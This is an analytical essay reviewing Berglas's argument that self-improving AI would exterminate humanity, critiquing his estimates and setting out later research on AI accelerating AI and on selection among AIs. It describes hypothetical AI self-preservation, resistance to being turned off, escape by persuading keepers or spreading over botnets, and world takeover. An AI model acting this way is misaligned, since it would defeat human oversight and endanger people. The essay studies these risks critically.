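# Anthony Berglas's essay "Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)"

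## The essay, its drafts and where it was read

*Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* is an essay that Anthony Berglas, a software engineer, first published on his website in 2008. He argues that a computer able to write programs about as well as people would start improving its own program and soon be far cleverer than anyone. He thinks it would then probably destroy humanity, because natural selection favours machines that look after themselves. He proposes outlawing the production of faster computer chips. He revised the essay until January 2012, ending with Draft 9, and replaced it in 2015 with a book, *When Computers Can Think*.

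Berglas was a programmer with a low opinion of most programs. The bibliography of Draft 9 lists another of his essays, *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail*, from 2008, and he summarizes its conclusion as that we do not really need computers at all. He may have been half joking, but the attitude helps explain why he considered a ban on fast chips a modest sacrifice, when many programmers would think it ruinous.

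### The ideas behind the argument

Berglas calls the machine that worries him an artificial intelligence, or a truly intelligent computer. The usual name now is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines AGI as a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones that are new to it. A chess program does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual tasks. Berglas calls such a machine "hyper intelligent".

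Berglas expects AGI to become superintelligent through recursive self-improvement, in which a program writes a better version of itself and that version does the same. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. The first gains would be small, since the machine would be barely able to improve itself, but each gain would make it better at finding the next. He thinks no other technology works like this. Aeroplanes do not design new aeroplanes, so they can improve no faster than human engineers can think. He calls the rapid rise in intelligence that he expects "the singularity". Other writers use the word more loosely, for almost any technological change too fast for people to follow.

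Draft 9 illustrates the process with an imaginary interview with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL explains that one of its first jobs was to review its own program code. It found 10,345 errors, and when it ran the corrected version of itself it found another 234, which the earlier errors had kept it from seeing. Oddly, the process in this example slows down, though HAL adds that "improvements are ongoing" and that no human could now understand its program.

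The other idea is natural selection, the spread of variants that survive and copy themselves better than their rivals. It needs variation, inheritance and competition, all of which are possible in software. Programs come in different versions, their copies inherit whatever is in them, and they can compete for computers to run on. Berglas therefore expects selection to continue among machines and to leave those that are good at surviving, a claim he himself calls "very tautological".

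### What Draft 9 contains

Berglas begins the introduction by comparing computers to cars. A modern car is more complex than one from the 1950s but does much the same job, and he thinks computers reached a similar plateau in the 1980s, by which time programmers had invented the word processor, the spreadsheet, the database and email. In his view, people therefore believe they know what computers can do, and hardly anyone notices the slow progress of artificial intelligence research. He takes the human brain as proof that intelligence is possible, since it runs on chemistry and electricity, and then discusses the self-improving machine.

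Under the heading "Silicon vs Meat Based Hardware", Berglas compares brains with computers and concludes that the hardware is already nearly powerful enough. People lack the software, which he suspects may be quite short because human DNA holds so little data.

"Advances in Artificial Intelligence" introduces the field to outsiders. It begins with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from around 1970, which could discuss a pile of toy blocks in English and move them on request. It ends with the robot cars that crossed a rough desert in 2005 and drove through simulated city streets in 2007. In between, Berglas acknowledges that logic programs could not cope with exceptions, such as a penguin being a bird that does not fly, and that a program could store any number of facts about feathers without knowing what a feather was. He writes that human-level intelligence is still a long way off, and he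 expects it to come from a mixture of techniques rather than one grand theory. He describes the result with a German joke, the *eierlegende Wollmilchsau*, a pig that also lays eggs and gives wool and milk.

Berglas discusses motives in "Love and Natural Selection". He argues that human love, loyalty and sense of beauty exist because they helped our ancestors to breed. In his view, a machine that never has children and needs no tribe would have no use for them, but it would still have reason to stay alive.

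He then turns to objections in the section "But We Could Just Turn It Off". He answers that you cannot turn off a computer that belongs to another company or government, and cannot easily turn off one that has spread over a botnet, a network of other people's computers under a hidden controller. He argues that if the first team kept its machine in a locked room, the machine would learn to persuade people to let it out, and less careful teams would soon build others. He also gives short replies to philosophers. To those who ask whether a machine's intelligence would be real or only simulated, he answers that it will be real enough if it destroys humanity.

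"Solutions" contains the chip moratorium and Berglas's reasons for rejecting two gentler proposals: Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to build a first AI that is reliably friendly to people, and Stuart Armstrong's plan for a chain of AIs in which each supervises a slightly cleverer one. In "Does It Really Matter?" Berglas considers whether people should welcome their replacement by machines as the next step in evolution, as apes once gave way to man. He can see the case for it, but writes that he has two little daughters whom he loves. An annotated bibliography follows the conclusion. One entry, with three question marks in place of an author, stands for a paper he wishes somebody would write, a serious analysis of real progress in AI.

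### How strong the claim is

Berglas is much more careful in the text than in the title, where AI "will kill". In the abstract he writes that a sufficiently powerful AI "would probably destroy humanity", but only if a computer first becomes about as good at programming as people are. Elsewhere he says the machines might leave a few humans alive in isolated parts of the world. In the conclusion he accepts that the singularity may never happen, because building an intelligent machine might be too hard for us.

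Berglas is certain only that an intelligent machine is possible, unless one believes in the supernatural. He thinks people may or may not manage to build one, but if they did, it would improve itself very quickly and the result would probably be the end of humanity. He puts no number on "probably". He drops this caution once, in the passage about his daughters, where he writes that AI "means their death".

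Berglas does not forecast a date for the singularity. By contrast, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word "singularity", wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The closest Draft 9 comes to a timetable is Berglas's remark that his "crude solution" might delay annihilation by a few decades or centuries. He calls the matter urgent because of the speed of the hardware, but he does not predict when anyone will write the software.

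The title may have more to do with the end of a line of descent than with a date two generations away. The deaths Berglas speaks of in the text are those of his own children. The body of the essay mentions grandchildren only once, in the section on natural selection, where he writes that all of our millions of ancestors successfully had grandchildren and asks the reader, "Will you?"

### What he took from earlier writers

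The idea of a self-improving machine was more than forty years old in 2008. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Berglas quotes Good's best-known line, that the first such machine is the last invention man need ever make. He leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, though he spends most of the essay arguing that this condition will fail.

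Berglas takes the word "singularity", which he calls trendy, from Vinge. He complains that Vinge put "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era" in a title and then did not really say how. He refers readers to Yudkowsky for an explanation of the basic danger. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with this risk, but Berglas considers his remedy, Friendly AI, wishful thinking.

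Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that a machine with almost any goal would try to keep existing and to gather resources, because both help with nearly any other goal. These aims are now called instrumental goals. Berglas makes the same point in Draft 9, noting that even an AI that wanted to prolong human life would first have to go on existing. But he objects that Omohundro derives a machine's goals from economics, when evolution drives economic behaviour in the first place. Omohundro's argument requires only that a machine has some goal and pursues it sensibly, while Berglas wants to explain which machines will exist at all.

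Berglas's debt to Bill Joy is harder to see. In 2000, the well-known computer scientist warned in *Wired* magazine about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Berglas finds the article rambling and rather egotistical, and takes up only its warning about machines. He thinks biotechnology is an overrated threat because our bodies have evolved to fight microbes over a very long time, and he expects some people to survive any of the other familiar disasters.

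In brackets under the entry for Vinge, Berglas states that he developed his ideas "largely independently of Vinge and Yudkowsky". This can't be checked, but it is easy to believe, because a programmer who wonders what would happen if programs could program will soon think of self-improvement. The ideas were still not new, and even the evolutionary part had forerunners that he does not list. Samuel Butler published "Darwin Among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2004 about how evolutionary pressure might shape future minds at humanity's expense. A more obvious influence is *A for Andromeda*, Fred Hoyle's 1961 television series and book, in which aliens invade the earth by sending it a computer program. Berglas uses the story twice, once for the scientist who is not allowed to switch off his own machine and once for an intelligence that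 travels to distant planets as a message.

### From the first version to the book

The essay was online by 13 June 2008, when a Wikipedia editor recorded retrieving it. The Wikipedia reference gives the title without "(Singularity)". Berglas may have added the word later, or the editor may have left it out.

Little is known about what else Berglas changed between 2008 and 2012, but Draft 9 shows a few signs of revision. The table of contents lists a section called "Evolution and Love", but the section itself is headed "Love and Natural Selection", so he seems to have renamed it without updating the contents. The HAL interview is not listed in the contents and may have been added later. Although Draft 9 is dated 2012, it describes AI as of 2008. No dated work in the bibliography is later than 2008, and the most recent advances Berglas describes are from 2007. He does not mention Watson, the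 IBM computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, though it would have suited his purpose well.

Berglas later put a notice at the top of Draft 9 to tell readers that ComputersThink.com had superseded it. He self-published *When Computers Can Think* in 2015. The paperback has 484 pages, while the essay has fewer than 8,000 words.

### Who read it

The only traceable responses to the essay are a few citations and some forum comments, which mostly mention it in passing.

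The most visible citation is in Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity, which in 2026 still credited Berglas with the claim that AI has no direct evolutionary motivation to be friendly to humans. Berglas writes more bluntly in Draft 9 that there is "simply nothing in it for the AI".

*Slowing Moore's Law* (Gwern Branwen, 2012), an online essay on how governments might hold back progress in computer chips, cites the chip ban in "Berglas 2009–2012" as an earlier, informal proposal of the same kind. The book-chapter version of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey lists Draft 9 in its references as an unpublished manuscript. The essay also came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, in which the institute's executive director answered criticism from Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. One commenter named Berglas,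 Theodore Kaczynski (the Unabomber) and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis as people who had written about giving up the technology altogether, though "in very different ways". Another had found the "little paper" interesting.

These readers cite Berglas for the argument from natural selection or for the moratorium. None cites him for recursive self-improvement, and they had little reason to when they could cite Good and Vinge. Berglas himself posted the argument from natural selection on LessWrong in 2014 and defended it in the comments.

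## Why Berglas thought machines would pass human intelligence

Before a program can start improving itself, somebody must write one that is clever enough and find a computer fast enough to run it. Berglas roughly estimates both requirements and concludes from each that human-level intelligence may not be far off.

### How fast the computer must be

Berglas writes that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 7,000 connections and firing roughly 200 times a second. A personal computer performs several billion operations a second, but only a few at a time, while neurons all work at once. He thinks the two are too different to compare directly, so he compares them on speech, a task both can do.

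Berglas says an ordinary desktop can understand speech almost as well as a person. The areas that do this in a person take up "well over 0.01%" of the brain's volume. If one desktop does the work of 0.01% of a brain, then 10,000 desktops would do the work of a whole brain. He concludes that a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop would probably be at least as powerful as a brain, and that engineers could soon build one with specialized hardware.

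The estimate of 10,000 desktops assumes that a desktop does the same job as the brain's speech areas, about as efficiently, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as those areas do. The first assumption is doubtful because speech programs in 2012 mostly turned sound into text and could interpret little of its meaning. A desktop was therefore doing only part of the job, which would make 10,000 too low. But the speech areas are said to make up "well over 0.01%" of the brain, which lowers the estimate. If they make up 1%, it falls to 100 desktops.

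The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the same method in the late 1990s, scaling up from the retina instead of from speech, and arrived at about 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain. If a desktop performs 5 billion operations a second, Berglas's estimate is close to Moravec's, at 5 × 10^13. But multiplying Berglas's figures of 100 billion neurons, 7,000 connections per neuron and 200 firings a second gives 1.4 × 10^17 signals a second, nearly 3,000 times his estimate. He never does this multiplication, and writes only that the brain could in theory do a "staggering" amount of computation.

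Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. His estimate lies between the two figures. One H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI work, performs about that many low-precision operations a second, and AI companies own tens of thousands of them. So the hardware did arrive, and Berglas's calculation was reasonable for one that takes up a single paragraph.

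### How long the program must be

To guess how much software people still have to write, Berglas turns to the genome, which he treats as the program for the brain. It has 3 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits of information, which makes about 750 megabytes. He uses 700, roughly what fits on a compact disc, and then narrows it down to the part that separates human intelligence from a chimpanzee's:

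700 MB × 10% × 1.5% × 1% ≈ 0.01 MB

Berglas estimates that the genetic difference behind people's greater intelligence than chimpanzees' amounts to about 10,000 bytes, less than a quarter of the length of his essay. He counts only the 1.5% of DNA that encodes genes, the 1% difference between chimpanzees and people within those genes, and the 10% of genes that he supposes affect intelligence. He infers that a few clever insights might solve artificial intelligence quite suddenly, and that if so small a change could turn an ape into a man, a machine cleverer than man might not be much harder to make.

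Berglas's number depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. The 10% is a guess, which he introduces with the word "say". By using only 1.5% of the genome, he leaves out the other 98.5%, most of which he considers junk, although he says that people and chimpanzees differ by 5% there. Applying that 5% to the omitted DNA gives 700 × 10% × 98.5% × 5%, or about 3.4 megabytes, over 300 times his number. Some of this DNA matters because it controls when and where genes are active. The biologists Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson argued in 1975 that such controls explain more of the difference between people and chimpanzees than the genes themselves do.

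Berglas could correctly reply that 3.4 megabytes is still tiny for a piece of software, but a short program can be hard to find. A good encryption key can be 16 bytes long, and nobody will ever guess it. There are 2^80,000 different files of 10,000 bytes, and ours evolved through hundreds of millions of years of variations tested on living animals. DNA also does nothing without a cell to read it. The size of the genome limits how much a programmer would have to write down, but it is a poor guide to how long it would take to work out what to write.

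One of his points here has held up well. Babies are not born intelligent, he writes, so their DNA must encode the "core algorithms and structures" that let them become intelligent. A short program would then be only a learner, and most of its knowledge would come from experience. Neural networks work much like this. A sample task in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models design experiments, uses a toy language model with 33.5 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. At four bytes each, these take up 134 megabytes, about forty times the larger DNA estimate. A training script, not a person, sets their values from text.

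### Whether the gains keep coming

Berglas argues that if people build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, it must be capable of understanding and improving a copy of itself. Here he overlooks the difference between one person and humanity. Thousands of specialists built today's AI systems over decades, and a machine as clever as one good programmer might be as unable to understand or improve them as most good programmers would be. But he also notes that software is trivial to duplicate, so one artificial programmer could quickly become a thousand, which largely answers the objection.

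The size of the gains is a harder problem. Berglas calls the process exponential, but it is exponential only if the gains don't shrink. If each new version is 10% more able than the last, fifty rounds multiply ability by 1.1^50, or about 117. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the machine can improve itself forever, but its total gain is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on, which levels off near 1.21 times its original ability. Similarly, the nuclear chain reaction he compares the process to dies out unless each splitting atom sets off, on average, at least one more.

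Berglas's imaginary interview with HAL does not settle whether the gains from self-improvement would shrink over time. The fall from 10,345 errors to 234, almost 98%, looks like a process running out of things to fix, but errors are a poor measure of intelligence because their number cannot fall below zero. HAL also made 5,345 substantial improvements during the first review, and it goes on to redesign its hardware and rewrite its whole intelligence to suit. HAL never says how much more intelligent any of this made it. Berglas needs the gains to grow or at least hold steady, and his only reason for thinking they would is that a smarter machine is better at making itself smarter. That may be true, but the remaining improvements may become harder to find as fast as the machine gets better at finding them.

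The economists Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026) formalise this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their starting model, A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve it. Growth depends on how much Ȧ rises when A rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. If Ȧ also rises by exactly 1%, A grows exponentially, as with steady 10% gains. If Ȧ rises by more than 1%, growth keeps speeding up. If it rises by less, A continues to grow, but at a falling percentage rate. They report that past progress in software and AI has fallen short of the condition for speeding up, unless one adds further feedback loops. AI systems that do the research themselves would be such a loop, so a record made almost entirely by human researchers can't refute Berglas. It does show that he can't support his conclusion just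 by calling progress exponential.

### The methods he expected

Berglas's forecast of how AI would work was mostly wrong. He expected a mixture of techniques built on formal logic, with Bayesian networks to handle probabilities, neural networks to define some concepts, and a few decision trees. He granted that neural networks had an "uncanny ability" to learn from noisy data. But he described what they learned as "unintelligible arrays of numbers" and thought they were probably of limited use for higher-level reasoning.

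Later in 2012, the year of Draft 9, a neural network won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a decade neural networks had taken over nearly the whole field. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that first learn to predict text. Developers then train them to work through problems step by step, and this reasoning has driven much of the recent progress. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Berglas was right that the arrays of numbers in neural networks are hard to read, but the networks turned out to be able to reason anyway.

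Berglas's claim that software was the limit is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues credit better algorithms with a 700-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2026, so there was certainly a great deal of software left to discover. Yet the method that succeeded needs enormous amounts of computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's capability as the product of the efficiency of its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so a shortage of hardware slows software progress too. This dependence on hardware supports Berglas's case for restricting chips but weakens his claim that software was holding AI back.

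### AI at work on AI

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a good part of the work of improving AI, so there was finally some evidence of how well AI can speed up its own development. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks that year studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic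 in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. Algorithms are only one of two factors in capability, so she thinks they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, and if experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She settles on about ten because the easy ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. If she is right, the loop weakens a lot with each pass, since making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress.

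A less exciting explanation for the doubling is that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might be the same improvement OpenAI had made a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research.

A second set of figures comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before the later training that teaches it to reason. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This looks like the acceleration that Berglas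 imagined, but the figures don't show who or what caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a lot of spare computing power at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's models were improving mainly through later training, so models can get much better with little change in this loss.

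Jaffe and Sherburn tested the research skill directly. In each of their eight tasks, an AI model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task set the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same score. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of the final results, ignoring the computing used, did not speed up in the same way and doubled only every 14.6 months.

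None of the 540 AI submissions that the testers classified contained a truly new component. The human submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, and when the testers withheld it from two models, their efficiency fell by about half. The models also didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind human researchers on concrete approaches. The test is slightly unfair, because a good idea that nobody published in 2026 counts as a miss.

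Whether all this becomes a self-sustaining loop depends on how much of the work still needs people. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's help with research was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, but they left out skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn included it, assuming that the trend on their small tasks also holds for research at the leading companies. They find that in a laboratory where AI directs everything, progress would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions about how much discovery speeds up when researchers are better. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

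## Why he thought natural selection would turn machines against people

Berglas thinks a machine much cleverer than people would not have the fondness for them that would make it safe. He traces human affection to needs that software does not have.

### Why a machine would not love us

Parents who loved their children fed and protected them, so more of those children lived to have children of their own. Our ancestors also survived better in tribes, and a tribe did better when its members helped each other. People disliked and did not help anyone who did not help others, so such a person was less likely to breed. Berglas says we want to make the world better for our children, our siblings and our tribe, in that order, and that we kill members of other tribes if necessary.

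A program does not grow old, so it needs no children to replace it. It needs no colleagues either, because it can take over another computer and replace whatever was running there with more of itself. More hardware makes it more intelligent, which helps it get still more hardware and fight off rivals. Berglas expects this to end with one intelligence in control of the world. People would be using resources that it could use itself, and they might wreck the planet it runs on. He asks why it would "waste even 1% of the world's resources on man", and points out that no other man-like hominids are left.

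The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, gives a reason to doubt this. Human values also came out of harsh competition, so competition can't always destroy them. Berglas could answer that competition produced love only because our ancestors had babies and tribes. But machines might have something similar. When Berglas later posted his argument on LessWrong, one commenter noted that signals take much longer to cross the world than a room. An AI might therefore have to run separate copies in different cities, and these could be something like children. In extracts from his book that he posted there, Berglas allows that distinct AIs would sometimes cooperate and would want a reputation for honesty. But that would give them little reason to be good to people, who would have nothing to offer them.

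### Where the drive to dominate comes from

Berglas gives three explanations in Draft 9 for why a machine would try to take over, and he moves between them without separating them.

One is selection among AIs, which would favour those good at seizing and holding hardware. This selection requires a population of AIs and time.

Instrumental goals could lead even a single machine to seek power, without natural selection. Berglas counts control of the world among these goals, because a competitor could otherwise destroy the machine before it reached its goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes the general idea that many kinds of agent will find power useful for their goals and hence will pursue it. But an agent that would find power useful doesn't always have reason to pursue it. A machine that books your holiday could do it better if it owned the airline, but buying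 the airline would cost far more than the holiday is worth. The argument works best for a machine that has an unlimited goal and can get power easily.

Berglas's remaining explanation is that people will use AIs to beat rival politicians, companies, research groups and nations, so the machines will get competitive goals from whoever controls them. This is the easiest of the three explanations to believe, because it requires only that the AI be obedient. But by itself it explains only why AIs would help some people against others. To end humanity, the machines would also have to escape control, and Berglas again needs selection or instrumental goals to explain why they would then turn against everyone.

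Berglas sums up with the tautology that a machine with a talent for taking over the world would "by definition, be good at world domination". He concludes that if just one AI out of a large number wanted to dominate the world and was capable of it, then it would. This is true, but it doesn't show that such an AI will ever exist.

A large number of AIs helps Berglas's case. If each had an independent chance of one in a thousand of being both willing and able, the chance of at least one among a thousand would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But whether an AI is able depends on what the others do. If the other 999 and their owners would stop any AI that tried, adding more AIs would not make success more likely. Berglas also remarks that only survivors will be alive in the future, but wheat and dogs have survived by being useful to people.

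### Existence as the only goal

In 2014, shortly before his book came out, Berglas posted a bolder version of the argument on LessWrong under the title *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. Nick Bostrom's thesis, as Jessica Taylor quotes it from his book *Superintelligence*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is clever enough to turn the whole universe into them.

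In Draft 9, Berglas treated survival as a means to a machine's other goals. In the post, he instead calls existence the "one and only super goal" and treats everything else an agent does as a means to it. An apple tree grows juicy apples because people then look after it, which keeps its genes in existence. Likewise, a paperclip AI makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise turn it off.

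Berglas imagines several superintelligent AIs built to make paperclips. Once people lose control of them, they no longer need to make paperclips to survive. If one loses its goal through a random error, it stops spending effort on paperclips, becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person may keep it up for a long time, but a puff of wind eventually knocks it over, and it never stands up again by itself. If he is right, even an AI that started out friendly to people would not stay friendly.

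Berglas thinks selection would also operate among the software components inside a single AI. If someone writes a better theorem prover, the AI will switch to it and the old one will in effect die. AIs might swap components much as bacteria swap DNA, until it made little sense to count them as separate AIs. But the theorem prover example counts against his argument, because the AI keeps the prover that is best at proving theorems, so which components survive depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI trying to make paperclips would choose the components that led to more paperclips.

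Much of the post also depends on two meanings of "goal". An apple tree's goal, in Berglas's sense, is the effect that has kept its genes around. An AI has a goal in the ordinary sense if it chooses actions for their expected results. The two kinds of goal lead to different behavior, though Berglas says the AI's choice need not be conscious and "the effect is the same". A toaster stays in the kitchen because it makes toast, but it doesn't resist being thrown out. One commenter made the same point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which played to win but had no goal, in the ordinary sense, of existing.

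Natural selection doesn't really defeat the orthogonality thesis either, because the thesis is about what kinds of mind are possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrow version of it, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Such an agent could exist and still lose out to others later. Berglas conceded this in the comments, where he called the thesis "obviously sound for an instant" and said the stability of goals was the real issue.

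### How quickly a paperclip maker would lose

Suppose an AI whose only goal is to exist grows by 10% in each period, while a paperclip maker of the same initial size grows by 9% because it spends some of its resources on paperclips. After t periods, the first AI is (1.10/1.09)^t times as large as the second, which is about 2.5 times after 100 periods and about 9,250 times after 1,000. A small handicap does become decisive, as Berglas says, but only if both machines survive and keep competing for that long.

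In his own story, the AI that loses its goal starts as one of several. If it were one of a thousand equal machines, it would need about 756 periods to catch up with the other 999 combined, which would give them plenty of time to notice and destroy it.

The handicap may also disappear. Some commenters worked out that the winner would depend on how patient each machine was. A paperclip maker that valued future paperclips almost as much as present ones could make very few until it had beaten its rivals. If it grew by 9.99% instead of 9%, the other machine would be less than 10% ahead after 1,000 periods. An impatient machine whose only goal was power might lose to it.

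### The argument on LessWrong

The post scored −13, which one reader worked out to be 6 votes for and 19 against. A critic called it "really long and full of unsupported statements", and even a sympathetic reader thought Berglas should have linked to the book extracts instead of pasting them in. Another reader wondered whether people had voted it down for disagreeing with MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Someone replied that the forum's most popular post was a criticism of MIRI.

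Some objections were better than the score suggests. One commenter argued that natural selection needs time, so a newly built AI with no evolutionary history might do almost anything. Another replied that selection needs iterations rather than years, so an AI that sent out many slightly different copies of itself could evolve much faster than people. *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, another LessWrong post, adds that code can cross the planet in seconds, while a living cell must pass bulky DNA to a neighbour. Machines could also pass on what they had learned, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how this changes the speed of evolution. These points make rapid evolution plausible once there are many AIs, but the first one would still act on whatever goals its makers had given it.

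One objection is that people design AIs and can choose their goals. A commenter suggested an AI that does one task and then shuts down. Selection wouldn't necessarily eliminate such a machine, since most ordinary programs already finish and stop, and people start them again when they need them. Berglas answers that designers may choose the starting goal, but it won't last.

Several readers replied that a capable AI would guard against value drift, the gradual change of an agent's goals as it copies or modifies itself. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would make fewer of them if its goal changed. Preserving its goals is one of Omohundro's instrumental goals, so Berglas could no longer simply borrow Omohundro's reasoning as he had in Draft 9. One commenter credited the users Viliam_Bur and cousin_it with the point that the goal would be hard to change, and suggested that the AI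 keep its source code on several synchronized hard drives. Simple copying errors are easy to prevent. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about three in a trillion.

Redesign is a harder problem because the AI must predict how a cleverer and more complicated version of itself will behave before it upgrades. A commenter doubted that it could do this reliably. The economist Joshua Gans shows in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that under some designs a paperclip AI may refuse to develop more powerful abilities, because it would have the same trouble controlling them as people have controlling AI. That would protect its goal but leave it open to defeat by a more reckless machine.

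A few readers defended Berglas. One, mwengler, thought that an AI with several competing values would be more adaptable, and that any mechanism for fixing a core value would probably make it less robust. Another found it almost self-evident that AIs whose values drift would outlast those whose values don't, since their copies would vary and the fittest would spread. A third thought the main point was valid if "goal" was meant only in the sense that genes have goals. They may be right if many machines compete for a long time, but the first AI could prevent this by destroying its rivals early in their development. Berglas admits that natural selection would not apply to a single AI without competitors. He thinks this state would be unstable because a part of the AI that started improving itself would come to dominate the rest, but he does not explain why the other parts would allow this.

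The objection closest to how AI companies work today is that people already choose assistants that seem friendly to them. Berglas accepts that owners select software as long as they are in charge, and compares present software to farm animals, which are selected for traits such as speed in horses and fatness in pigs. He expects this selection by owners to end when software becomes intelligent enough to look after its own survival.

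Berglas had more trouble explaining human behaviour. When a commenter said that people have many goals unrelated to survival or reproduction, he replied, "I challenge you to find one." Another commenter offered suicide, celibacy and dying for strangers. Berglas said these were good examples and he would use them, but that such behaviour was rare. He also admitted that natural selection can "explain just about anything". This weakens his position a lot. If dying for a stranger can count as a way of existing, so can being kind to people, and we can't use the theory to predict which to expect from a machine.

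### Later work on selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, has since made a similar but more careful argument. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AIs will meet the conditions for natural selection, partly because he expects many AIs that improve gradually rather than one that suddenly takes over.

In Hendrycks's account, rivalry between people drives the selection, so the trouble begins while they are still in charge. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. An AI that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, but he means only that it spreads the AI's own information at others' expense. The AI need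 not intend this, just as a lion can kill another male's cubs without knowing about genes. Unlike Berglas in the post, Hendrycks doesn't have to claim that every agent secretly aims to exist. He also thinks people could resist these pressures through better-designed objectives, checks on what happens inside AIs, and regulation.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that breeding is a kind of selection too. Wolves became dogs because people preferred tame animals, and developers can likewise prefer obedient AIs, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which went feral, copying themselves without human interference, could be very dangerous. In a popular version of the article, Boudry (2025) says the crucial question about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved through natural selection. Berglas also thought machines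 would be tame as long as people controlled which ones ran, so the disagreement is over whether natural selection would replace that control.

Domestication can still produce traits that nobody chose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to twenty AI agents that ran the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. The researchers replaced agents that went bankrupt with altered copies of successful ones. Where wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Where agents paid for every piece of text they wrote and mistakes were free, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the surviving agents had instructions not to show their working, such as "Silence is mandatory."

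The agents had no information about the payments or the bankruptcies, so none of them was trying to survive. This supports Berglas's claim that selection can shape a machine's behaviour without anyone intending it. But the experiment produced agents that calculated badly, not agents with anything like a wish to dominate. The survivors' behaviour also depended on the experimenters' rules, and a fine for wrong answers made them accurate.

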